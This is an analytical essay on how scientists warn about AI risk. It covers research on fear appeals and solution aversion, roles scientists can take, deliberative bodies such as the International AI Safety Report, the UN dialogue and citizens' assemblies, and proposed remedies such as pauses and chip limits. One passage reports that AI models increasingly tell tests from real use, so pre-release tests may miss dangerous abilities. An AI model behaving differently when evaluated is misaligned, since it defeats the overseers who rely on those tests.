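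Medicine has a good example of an alarm without a remedy. In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control reported five cases of a rare pneumonia among young gay men in Los Angeles. Its doctors knew neither the cause nor a treatment. Other doctors read the report, recognised similar cases among their own patients and reported them, and within two years virologists had isolated the virus behind AIDS. Drugs that controlled the virus well did not arrive until the mid-1990s. If the first doctors had waited for a remedy before reporting the cases, the search for one would have started later.

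The doctors who read that report knew what to look for and whom to tell. Hinton's appeal to young researchers to work on safety was similar, because it addressed people with the skills to act on it. His newspaper and television interviews mostly reached people without those skills, and psychologists have a more serious objection to alarming that audience.

### Frightening people who have nothing to do

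A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into doing something. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes its usual form as a warning that something extremely bad will happen to you if you do not adopt the recommended behaviour. Hinton's warning described something extremely bad but recommended no behaviour. According to *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, an article about warnings of long-lasting industrial chemicals in water, people who are frightened without being told what to do may avoid thinking about the threat or deny that it exists. Others may believe in it and give up.

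Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, built this idea into a theory in 1992. She called it the extended parallel process model, and *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* describes it as a sequence of judgements that the hearer makes:

1. The hearer judges the threat, asking how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect him or her (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or remote, the hearer ignores the message.
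2. If the threat seems both serious and likely, the hearer judges efficacy, asking whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether he or she can take it (self-efficacy).
3. If the answer to both is yes, the hearer accepts the message and acts to reduce the danger.
4. If the answer to either is no, the hearer works on reducing the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

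Someone who believed Hinton in 2023 would have thought the threat as severe as a threat can be and expected it to affect them. They would then have looked for an effective response, but Hinton himself said there might not be one. Few listeners could have contributed to alignment research in any case. On Witte's theory, the warning should therefore have failed worst with the people it convinced.

Psychologists have tested the theory many times, mostly on health advice. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. For each sample they compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured the difference in attitudes, intentions or behaviour as

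$$d=\frac{\text{mean of the frightened group}-\text{mean of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}} .$$

A positive $d$ means that people moved in the direction the message recommended, and a negative one means that the message backfired. The average was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35, so frightening messages work modestly on average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the frightened group will score higher than one from the comparison group with probability $\Phi(0.29/\sqrt{2})\approx 58\%$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the messages had no effect, the probability would be 50%.

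Fear appeals don't generally backfire without reassurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for a strong version of Witte's idea, that fear appeals with no statement about efficacy do harm. They found support for a weaker version, that such messages work less well than those with an efficacy statement. Across all the theories they tested, they could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

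Single experiments vary widely around that average. In a study of messages about condoms and HIV, people who read that condoms prevent infection moved towards the advice ($d=0.76$), while people who read that infection is possible even with a condom moved slightly away from it ($d=-0.19$). Each figure came from only 30 people. In an experiment on exercise, a frightening message with no efficacy statement did better than any other version, at 1.42. The table of results contains examples of both backfire and success, which is a good reason to trust the average more than the examples.

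Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what the messages contained. Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 analysis, and the two share many studies, so the 2022 analysis is a refinement and not an independent check. It covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and leaves out attitudes to concentrate on intentions and behaviour.

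| What the frightening message included | Comparisons | Effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the recommended action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| Doubt about whether it works | 17 | 0.23 |
| A statement that the action is hard to take | 10 | 0.09 |

The last row overlaps with the others because coders recorded separately whether a message described the action as effective and whether it described it as easy. Only saying that the action works made a reliable difference. Telling people they were capable of taking it had no detectable added effect, contrary to Witte's theory, though researchers have rarely varied that on its own. The messages closest here to "I'm not sure there is a solution" are those that cast doubt on the action. Even they had a positive effect, although this result is based on only seventeen comparisons.

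Bigsby and Albarracín also picked out 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a frightening message and only the information about efficacy varied. The gap was much larger in these, with $d=0.79$. That is strong evidence for adding a workable action to a warning if one exists, and they advise always saying that the recommended action works. This doesn't help a scientist who has no such action to recommend, because he can't honestly tell people that an action will protect them when he thinks it won't.

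Hinton's warning also falls outside this research because it recommended no action. All the messages studied came with a recommendation, which is why they counted as fear appeals. Even the ones "without efficacy" told people to get vaccinated or stop smoking, but didn't add that this would help. Most adults already believe that vaccines prevent disease, so they can infer that the advice would work. They have no such belief to rely on when a warning recommends nothing. The meta-analyses therefore remove one reason to expect Hinton's warning to backfire, but they don't show that it didn't.

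The topics studied also make the findings hard to apply to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, where a person can usually reduce his or her own risk. The effect size was 0.55 for warnings about cancer, but only 0.06 for the 11 comparisons on environmental and social concerns, where one person's action makes little difference. An effect of 0.06 means a 52% chance of outscoring someone in the comparison group, against 50% for no effect. If warnings about AI are more like the environmental and social messages than the cancer ones, fear may neither motivate people nor put them off.

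Making a warning still more frightening seems a poor way to improve it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 comparisons between moderately and highly frightening versions of a message, and the difference was close to zero ($d=-0.05$). In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín advised against relying on fear alone and preferred to train people in the skills they need. She also pointed out that the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of fear.

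Other researchers are more sceptical of fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute going back at least to the 1960s, in which opponents argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The sceptics' best evidence concerns what people do rather than what they say they will do. A 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which set stricter conditions for including studies, found no significant overall effect on behaviour, though it did find one when the message or the audience was high in both kinds of efficacy. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart got no more people vaccinated against tetanus than a plain one.

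A warning about AI has to be believed before it can change behaviour. In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages about climate change increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they offered one. This happened only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. If the finding held up, it would count directly against Hinton's approach, but it is too contested to rely on heavily. In a 2021 replication, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues describe psychologists as divided on the question.

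### When the remedy makes people doubt the danger

When a scientist does offer a remedy, people who dislike it may decide that there was never much of a problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do, and Campbell and Kay suggested that this is partly because Republicans dislike the policies that usually come with it.

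In the main experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some also read about a policy of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market policy, such as one relying on innovative green technology. Everyone then estimated the warming. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). The policy made no difference to Democrats' estimates.

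Logically, a proposed tax has no bearing on the temperature forecast. Troy Campbell explained the result by saying that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". Liberals did the same when he and Aaron Kay switched the subject to crime. Participants who favoured gun control played down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The gap of 33 points looks enormous, but the samples in these experiments ranged from 120 to 188 people. Suppose that 40 Republicans read each version. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would then be

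$$0.33 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.22\times0.78}{40}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{40}} \approx 0.33\pm0.20,$$

or anything from about 13 to 53 points. An effect probably exists, then, and nobody should rely on its size. Campbell and Kay themselves wanted larger samples.

Hinton could take some comfort from this. By offering no remedy in 2023, he gave conservatives no tax or regulator to object to. But leaving out a remedy may not protect a speaker, because people guess what the speaker wants. Fortune, for example, read a demand for regulation into the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Someone who hates regulation would have reacted to Fortune's article the same way as to an explicit demand.

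Campbell and Kay compared a remedy that Republicans disliked with one they liked, and more than half of the Republicans offered the second accepted the forecast. This doesn't show that a warning works better with no remedy at all. A speaker could instead conclude that it is better to offer several remedies, or to find one that suits the audience. That is harder for AI, where no measure has the reputation that green technology has among people who dislike taxes.

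Fear-appeal researchers mostly measure what people intend to do, while Campbell and Kay measured what people believe. Offering a remedy could therefore reduce belief in a warning and still lead more people to act. If belief fell from 55% to 22%, the largest drop in the experiment, the remaining believers would have to become two and a half times as likely to act for the same number of people to act. That is possible if they previously had nothing to do. But passing a law takes votes from people who will never do anything else about AI, so losing believers matters more there.

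### What role Hinton was playing

Scientists who recommend anything may lose their reputation for impartiality, which gives them their own reason to hesitate. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles scientists can take. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions but doesn't tell them what to decide. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker sets out the possible actions, with the evidence on each, and lets others choose.

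Pielke thinks the right role for a scientist depends on the problem. When a tornado is coming, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a meteorologist who says where it is heading has more or less settled what to do. With abortion, people disagree about values, and facts won't settle it. In cases like that, or where the facts are very uncertain, a scientist who gets involved has to choose between arguing for one option and helping people to see all of them. Hinton talked about AI as if it were a tornado, since it threatens everyone. But experts disagree about whether the threat exists, and people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for better medicine.

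Hinton didn't fit neatly into any of Pielke's roles in 2023. He stopped being a pure scientist when he left Google to speak to the public. He sounded like an arbiter when he disclaimed any expertise on policy, but no government had asked him a question. He was an advocate when he asked for comparable spending on safety. He never acted as an honest broker, because he didn't lay out the options. His call to "get together and think hard about it" is better understood as a request for somebody else to do that job. Pielke thinks a varied group of experts can do it better than one person.

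Hinton's dismissal of the pause is awkward because it removed an option from the discussion based on a political forecast, and a Turing Award winner knows no more about politics than a well-read journalist. Pielke warns against "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists push a political choice while claiming only to report the science. Hinton was answering a reporter's question and wasn't hiding anything, but many readers would have assumed that a leading expert on neural networks had found a technical flaw in the idea.

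He probably had more freedom to make recommendations than scientists tend to assume. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist. The statement had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the versions changed how much people trusted climate scientists in general.

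Advocacy in itself therefore did no detectable harm to the scientist's credibility, but advocating nuclear power did. This fits well with solution aversion, though dislike of nuclear power is only one possible explanation. Readers may also have found it odd for a climate scientist to recommend it. And a single statement from a fictional scientist is a mild test compared with years of interviews given by a man whose opinions make headlines.

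Scientists seem to lose much more trust when they take sides between politicians. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted *Nature* far less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* hardly rose. Hinton was not proposing any remedy in May 2023 that could offend a Republican, but he was already making his joke about the invasion of the Capitol. Zhang's results suggest that the joke may have lost him more trust among Trump's voters than a modest request for safety research would have.

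## What a call for collective deliberation asks for

In 2023 Hinton asked people to get together and think hard about AI, but he didn't say who should meet, what they should decide or when they should stop. Scientists could have answered him by pooling their research, governments by negotiating, and ordinary citizens by deliberating, and by late 2026 all three groups were doing so. These are all forms of collective deliberation, which means working out together what to do without fixing the answer beforehand.

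| | Who takes part | What they decide | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists pooling research | Experts, picked for their knowledge | What the evidence shows and how sure anyone can be | On publication, until work starts on the next edition |
| Governments negotiating | Diplomats with instructions from home | What states will commit themselves to | When they agree or give up |
| Citizens deliberating | Members of the public, usually drawn by lot | What society should value and which risks it should accept | On a date the organisers set in advance |

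Only governments can make anyone obey. Scientists and citizens need a government or a company to act on their conclusions.

### Scientists: the International AI Safety Report

Hinton's appeal sounds most like a request for scientists to pool their research, and he later joined such an effort. He is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and which Yoshua Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the report is produced. A team of more than 30 writes the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to nominees of governments and international bodies, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers consider the comments and adopt those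 they think appropriate.

Governments can therefore object to a sentence but can't remove it. They have more power over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. China has a nominee on the Report's advisory panel, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, does not.

The Report can describe risks and safeguards, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, so Bengio can't use it to ask companies to slow down, though he wants them to. Some readers found recommendations in it anyway. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the Canadian think tank IISD, says that the Report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. This is an easy mistake to make, because a finding that several safeguards together catch more failures than one is close to advice.

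The writers hope to help with what they call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, a range that a minister could use to justify almost any timetable.

The Report is more useful on narrower points. One is that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities. A regulator planning to rely on such tests needs to know that, but findings like this date quickly. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) updated the previous edition in October and again a month later.

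### Governments: the UN Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do with the panel's findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The 40-member panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva, and will deliver a full assessment in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

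The Geneva meeting resulted in a summary, which its co-chairs issued in September. They noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In other words, governments disagree about what to govern, what to do first and who should do it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the next steps. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation.

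If everything goes well, the UN will then have an agreed list of priorities, but no rule that any company must follow. Hinton told members of Congress in September 2026 that they had "maybe a year" to set up safeguards, which would end at about the time of that review.

The panel and the Dialogue also leave some questions out of the discussion. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN assumes AI must spread to every country and asks only how to manage that spread. The panel has a "non-political" mandate, but he points out that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political. If McNeil is right, the UN settled part of the answer before anyone met. His criticism doesn't show that this answer is wrong, since poorer countries may well want the technology.

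### Citizens: forty people in Lausanne

Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite a random sample of the public, draw members from those who accept, inform them about the subject, and have them discuss it and make recommendations. In the largest assemblies, about 100 people deliberate over about 20 days, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, held a smaller one on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

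EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly's members were chosen. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers picked 40 of them by a lottery weighted to match the population on age, sex, education and politics as closely as possible. Without the weighting, the assembly would probably have had too many graduates, who were 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group. The members spent the first day learning about AI, then chose the issues that mattered most to them and drafted proposals, all without using AI.

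In the questionnaire, 81% of respondents were very worried about hacking and other malicious uses of AI, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Seventy per cent wanted strict public control of AI development. After four days, the assembly made 20 proposals on five issues, including a federal AI office, help for people changing careers, and labels on work made by humans. Loss of control was not one of the five issues, but in their opening message the members asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. They called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted politicians to act without delay.

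Nobody can tell from this how much the four days changed anyone's mind. The 734 respondents and the 40 members were different groups, and a list of proposals isn't an answer to a questionnaire. A deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin of Stanford devised in 1988, deals with this problem. The organisers ask participants the same questions before and after the discussions, and put them to a control group that doesn't deliberate. If $A$ is the share who agree with a statement, the effect of deliberating is

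$$(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})_{\text{participants}}-(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}} .$$

Subtracting the control group's change removes the influence of that month's news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a poll from October 2025, on regulating systems that make decisions about work, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants nationwide and a control group of 273, plus 52 participants from Colorado and a control group of 67. Polls of this size can detect only large shifts. If opinion is evenly split and only the final answers of participants and controls are compared, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points for the national groups and 18 for Colorado.

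A month later the same laboratory assembled 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. They preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. However, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that in discussion they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. People who deliberate about AI don't necessarily end up wanting less of it, so someone who recommends deliberation because they expect the public to demand a halt may be disappointed.

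### Why people might do better together

The most obvious argument for deliberation is that nobody knows the answer. But it doesn't follow that a larger group will find it. Suppose $n$ people, an odd number, vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} .$$

A majority of 41 voters is right about 90% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. These figures assume that voters judge independently, whereas assembly members all hear the same experts. On a technical question such as whether a safety test can be trusted, forty lay people may all make the same mistake.

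No expert knows the right answer to how much risk to accept for better medicine. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* separates such questions of value from technical ones. Assemblies are well suited to setting out values and judging afterwards whether institutions respected them, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy.

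People who bear a risk have a claim to be asked about it, even if they know less than the experts. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore applies this to a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act. She observes that the statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. Her complaint would apply to most scientists' warnings, though less to Hinton's, because he appealed to everyone.

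A lottery is an odd way to give people a say, though, because Swiss voters didn't choose the 40 members and can't remove them. Defenders of assemblies reply that a representative sample resembles the population more than a parliament does, and that its members have time to study. An assembly therefore has a better claim to advise than to rule, and governments tend to give it only an advisory role. In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology, and the Commission promised that these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

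A settlement that everyone helped to make may also last longer. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, compares AI companies to hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter who loses faith in the others will leave to chase a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth $S$ to a company and racing ahead is worth $H$, and that slowing down is worth nothing if even one rival races. With $n$ companies, each of which keeps its word with probability $r$, a company should slow down only if

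$$r^{\,n-1}S > H .$$

With six companies and $r=0.9$, the slowdown must be worth 1.7 times as much as racing. If inspections raise $r$ to 0.99, it needs to be worth only 1.05 times as much. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance about one another more than they need a world authority. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government, and propose an independent citizens' assembly.

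The calculation supports inspections, but it is less clear whether it supports the assembly. Forty or even a thousand citizens can't look inside a data centre, so they would depend on the same inspectors. The citizens could make it more embarrassing for a company to break its word, but that seems unlikely to stop a government that believed it was about to win.

### Deadlines, delay and the person listening at home

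Companies continue to develop AI while other people deliberate. The UN's own panel made the point in July, warning that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). How much this matters depends on how soon one expects disaster. Take Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control within three years, and spread the risk evenly. The ten months from late November 2026 to the UN review then carry a risk of

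$$1-(1-0.15)^{10/36}\approx 4\% .$$

By Hinton's figure, the chance of extinction over the same ten months is at most about 0.6%. The added risk from waiting is smaller than either number, because an earlier law would have removed only part of the danger. It could still be a very large risk to take just so that governments can agree on priorities.

Landemore accepts that time may be short. She proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to put questions to hundreds of millions of users and publish a draft set of principles within months. Online discussions would then improve the draft. National and global assemblies could replace it later if there was time, and otherwise the world would at least have the draft. She admits that it would have limited legitimacy and that the chatbots' own values could distort the result. The companies would also be running a public consultation about themselves.

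Companies may have reasons to want a long discussion. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring organisations that use AI for important decisions about people to assess the risks and notify those affected. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it. In *From pause to progress*, two business leaders, Saunders and Furman (2026), recalled telling readers that the delay was "an opportunity" to hear from more people. Schwent (2026) reports in *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* that the governor assembled a group of experts from industry, civil rights and privacy organisations, who met in private and reached unanimous agreement in March. The state then replaced the law with a narrower one.

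The civil rights and privacy experts agreed to the plan, which counts against calling the exercise a trick. But businesses had no new duties while the talks went on, so they could wait. Anyone bargaining for consumers had to choose between a weaker law and a longer delay. The group was unanimous, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was not satisfied, as the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) shows. A legislature that wants to deliberate without rewarding delay could let the existing rule take effect and replace it when the talks produce a better one.

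Companies can also influence a deliberation by choosing its questions. The forum on AI agents had Meta, Microsoft and four other firms as partners, and outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build fewer agents. Zhang, who ran an eight-day assembly of 40 Americans, wants public bodies to pay for such projects so that they don't depend on companies (*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, 2024).

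An ordinary person who hears Hinton on the radio gains little from any of this. Scientists and diplomats don't need that person's help, and nobody can just turn up at an assembly that picks its members by lot. Someone whose address was on the Swiss list had a 1 in 175 chance of becoming a member. Tang recounts that in 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent AI-made advertisements, and chose 447 people to deliberate. That is about 1 in 450, but everyone who received the message could reply with an idea. People who aren't invited can hold their own meeting, which a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI encourages, but they would then have to persuade somebody in power to listen.

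### Buying time to think

Deliberation is compatible with concrete measures. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 was meant to give time for deliberation. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public strongly supports it, and it is hard to imagine meeting either condition without a great deal of deliberation. Deliberation can also make emergency measures faster. If an assembly decides in advance what officials may do in an emergency, they can act within hours when one comes.

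The six-month pause that Hinton dismissed would have given time for the thinking he had asked for. Whether six months would have been enough depends on who was going to do the thinking. The Swiss assembly first met on 1 November 2025, and its organisers published the proposals in February. The UN's member states first met in Geneva in July 2026 and have until September 2027 to agree on which areas come first.

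## The simple remedies that have been proposed

The six-month pause is one of about ten measures that scientists, company employees and governments have proposed since March 2023. Several would stop or slow the development of AI. Others would make companies test a model, or get permission, before releasing it. Two would change how companies train their systems or what they use their computers for. Hinton's idea of a remedy in 2023 was "stop burning carbon", and five questions help in judging how close each proposal comes to that:

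- Can a speaker state it in one sentence?
- Does it name who must act?
- Would it be enough if people carried it out?
- Can outsiders check compliance?
- Does it answer the objection that a rival will carry on?

| Proposal | One sentence? | Names who must act? | Enough? | Checkable? | Answers the rival objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (March 2023) | Yes | Laboratories, then governments | No | Partly | Only if every laboratory joins |
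| International halt (Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025) | Yes | Governments | Yes, while it lasts | Mostly, by counting chips | Yes, by force if necessary |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (October 2025) | Yes | No | Yes, while it lasts | Not until someone defines the limit | Only if it is worldwide |
| Tools for slowing down (company employees, July 2026) | Just about | The US government | No | Partly | Yes, if the tools work |
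| Amodei's three steps (September 2026) | No | Companies, then governments | Unclear | The first step is | Only in the later steps |
| Testing and common standards (Finland and Norway, September 2026) | No | Companies and governments | No | Partly | Only if the main rivals join |
| Drug-style approval (Hinton, October 2026) | Yes | Companies and a regulator | Depends on the standard of proof | Yes, for released models | Only for products sold in the country |
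| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | No | Companies and governments | No | Partly | No |
| AI that cares about people (Hinton) | Yes | Developers, by implication | Perhaps | No | Only if the caring AI comes first |
| A third of computing for safety (Hinton) | Yes | Companies | Nobody knows | Yes, with audits | No |

The international halt comes closest to getting a yes on all five questions in the table, but governments seem less likely to adopt it than any other proposal there. Most of the others are requests that may be worth granting, though they would not be enough.

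### A pause, a prohibition and a halt

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the pause letter, which asked for an "immediate pause" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Longterm Wiki, the pause was to last at least six months and be accompanied by shared safety protocols and independent audits. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

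"More powerful than GPT-4" is a difficult limit to enforce because nobody knows how powerful a model will be until it exists. A company can measure in advance only what goes into the training, mainly the amount of computing. OpenAI had declined to publish that figure for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply couldn't have known exactly where to stop.

The October 2025 statement, from the same institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories and called them a bipartisan coalition. They included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

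The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions have been met. If "broad consensus" means nine experts in ten, the prohibition could last for decades, which many signatories would welcome. "Public buy-in" is just as vague. Most Americans in recent polls think AI is developing too fast, but a vote in one country could hardly decide the matter for the others.

It's also unclear where the prohibition begins. A company could lawfully build a system slightly less capable than a superintelligence. If that system could do AI research, it might help produce a superintelligence within months, perhaps before any inspector noticed. A workable law would therefore have to prohibit some activities short of building a superintelligence, such as letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised.

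In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without such monitoring. Governments would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. If a country built an illegal data centre and ignored all warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

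Inspectors could check the limit on chips fairly easily, since very few factories can make them and big data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. The ban on research seems like an odd extra, but the limit depends on it. In a year, eight such chips can perform roughly

$$8\times(4\times10^{14}\ \text{per second})\times(3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds})\approx10^{23}$$

useful training operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$, so somebody with eight chips would need 200 years to train it. But Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate the 200 years would shrink to one after

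$$\tfrac{8}{12}\times\log_2 200\approx 5\ \text{years}.$$

GPT-4 is a long way from superintelligence, so the limit would protect people for much longer than five years. It wouldn't protect them forever unless research also slowed, and a ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on chips.

Opponents object mainly to the harm a halt could do. Some think an authority that could inspect every large data centre on Earth would be a step towards tyranny. Patients would wait longer for any treatments that AI might discover, and attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centre to enforce the halt could itself cause a catastrophe.

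*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints remarks in which Soares compares AI to a bridge. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90% chance or more, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it. But closing a bridge only forces people to take a detour, whereas enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development could start a war. That risk hardly matters if the chance of destruction is 90%, but if it is 10%, a halt is justified only if war is unlikely and milder measures would leave most of the danger in place.

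### Preparing to slow down

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026, shortly after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

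The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* states that the letter contains no call for a stop or a pause. Some readers missed this. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described the request as a "very simple" one to slow development until people can control the models. By then 1,376 people had signed, at least a quarter of them anonymously.

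By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed the letter, according to a count that thezvi reprints. These are small minorities, though the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Soares criticized it more harshly, clause by clause. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while signatories might have in mind machines that replace humanity. He also saw no use for "security measures" or "oversight" against a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many signatures.

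That defence is reasonable if the signatures lead to something. The letter's request is so modest that a government could fund a few studies and claim to have met it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the company presumably expected to be able to accept the result. Still, the signatories take the objection about rivals seriously. They accept that no company can realistically slow down alone, and they ask for the means to do it together.

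Amodei went further in September. In his essay, which Mediafax quotes, he wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and that progress would still seem fast. He proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies, then coordinating the pace within the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They may discover that a model is dangerous, but admitting them doesn't slow anything down, and it costs a company much less than falling behind would. (Some critics regard warnings from AI companies as marketing anyway.)

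### Approving a model like a drug

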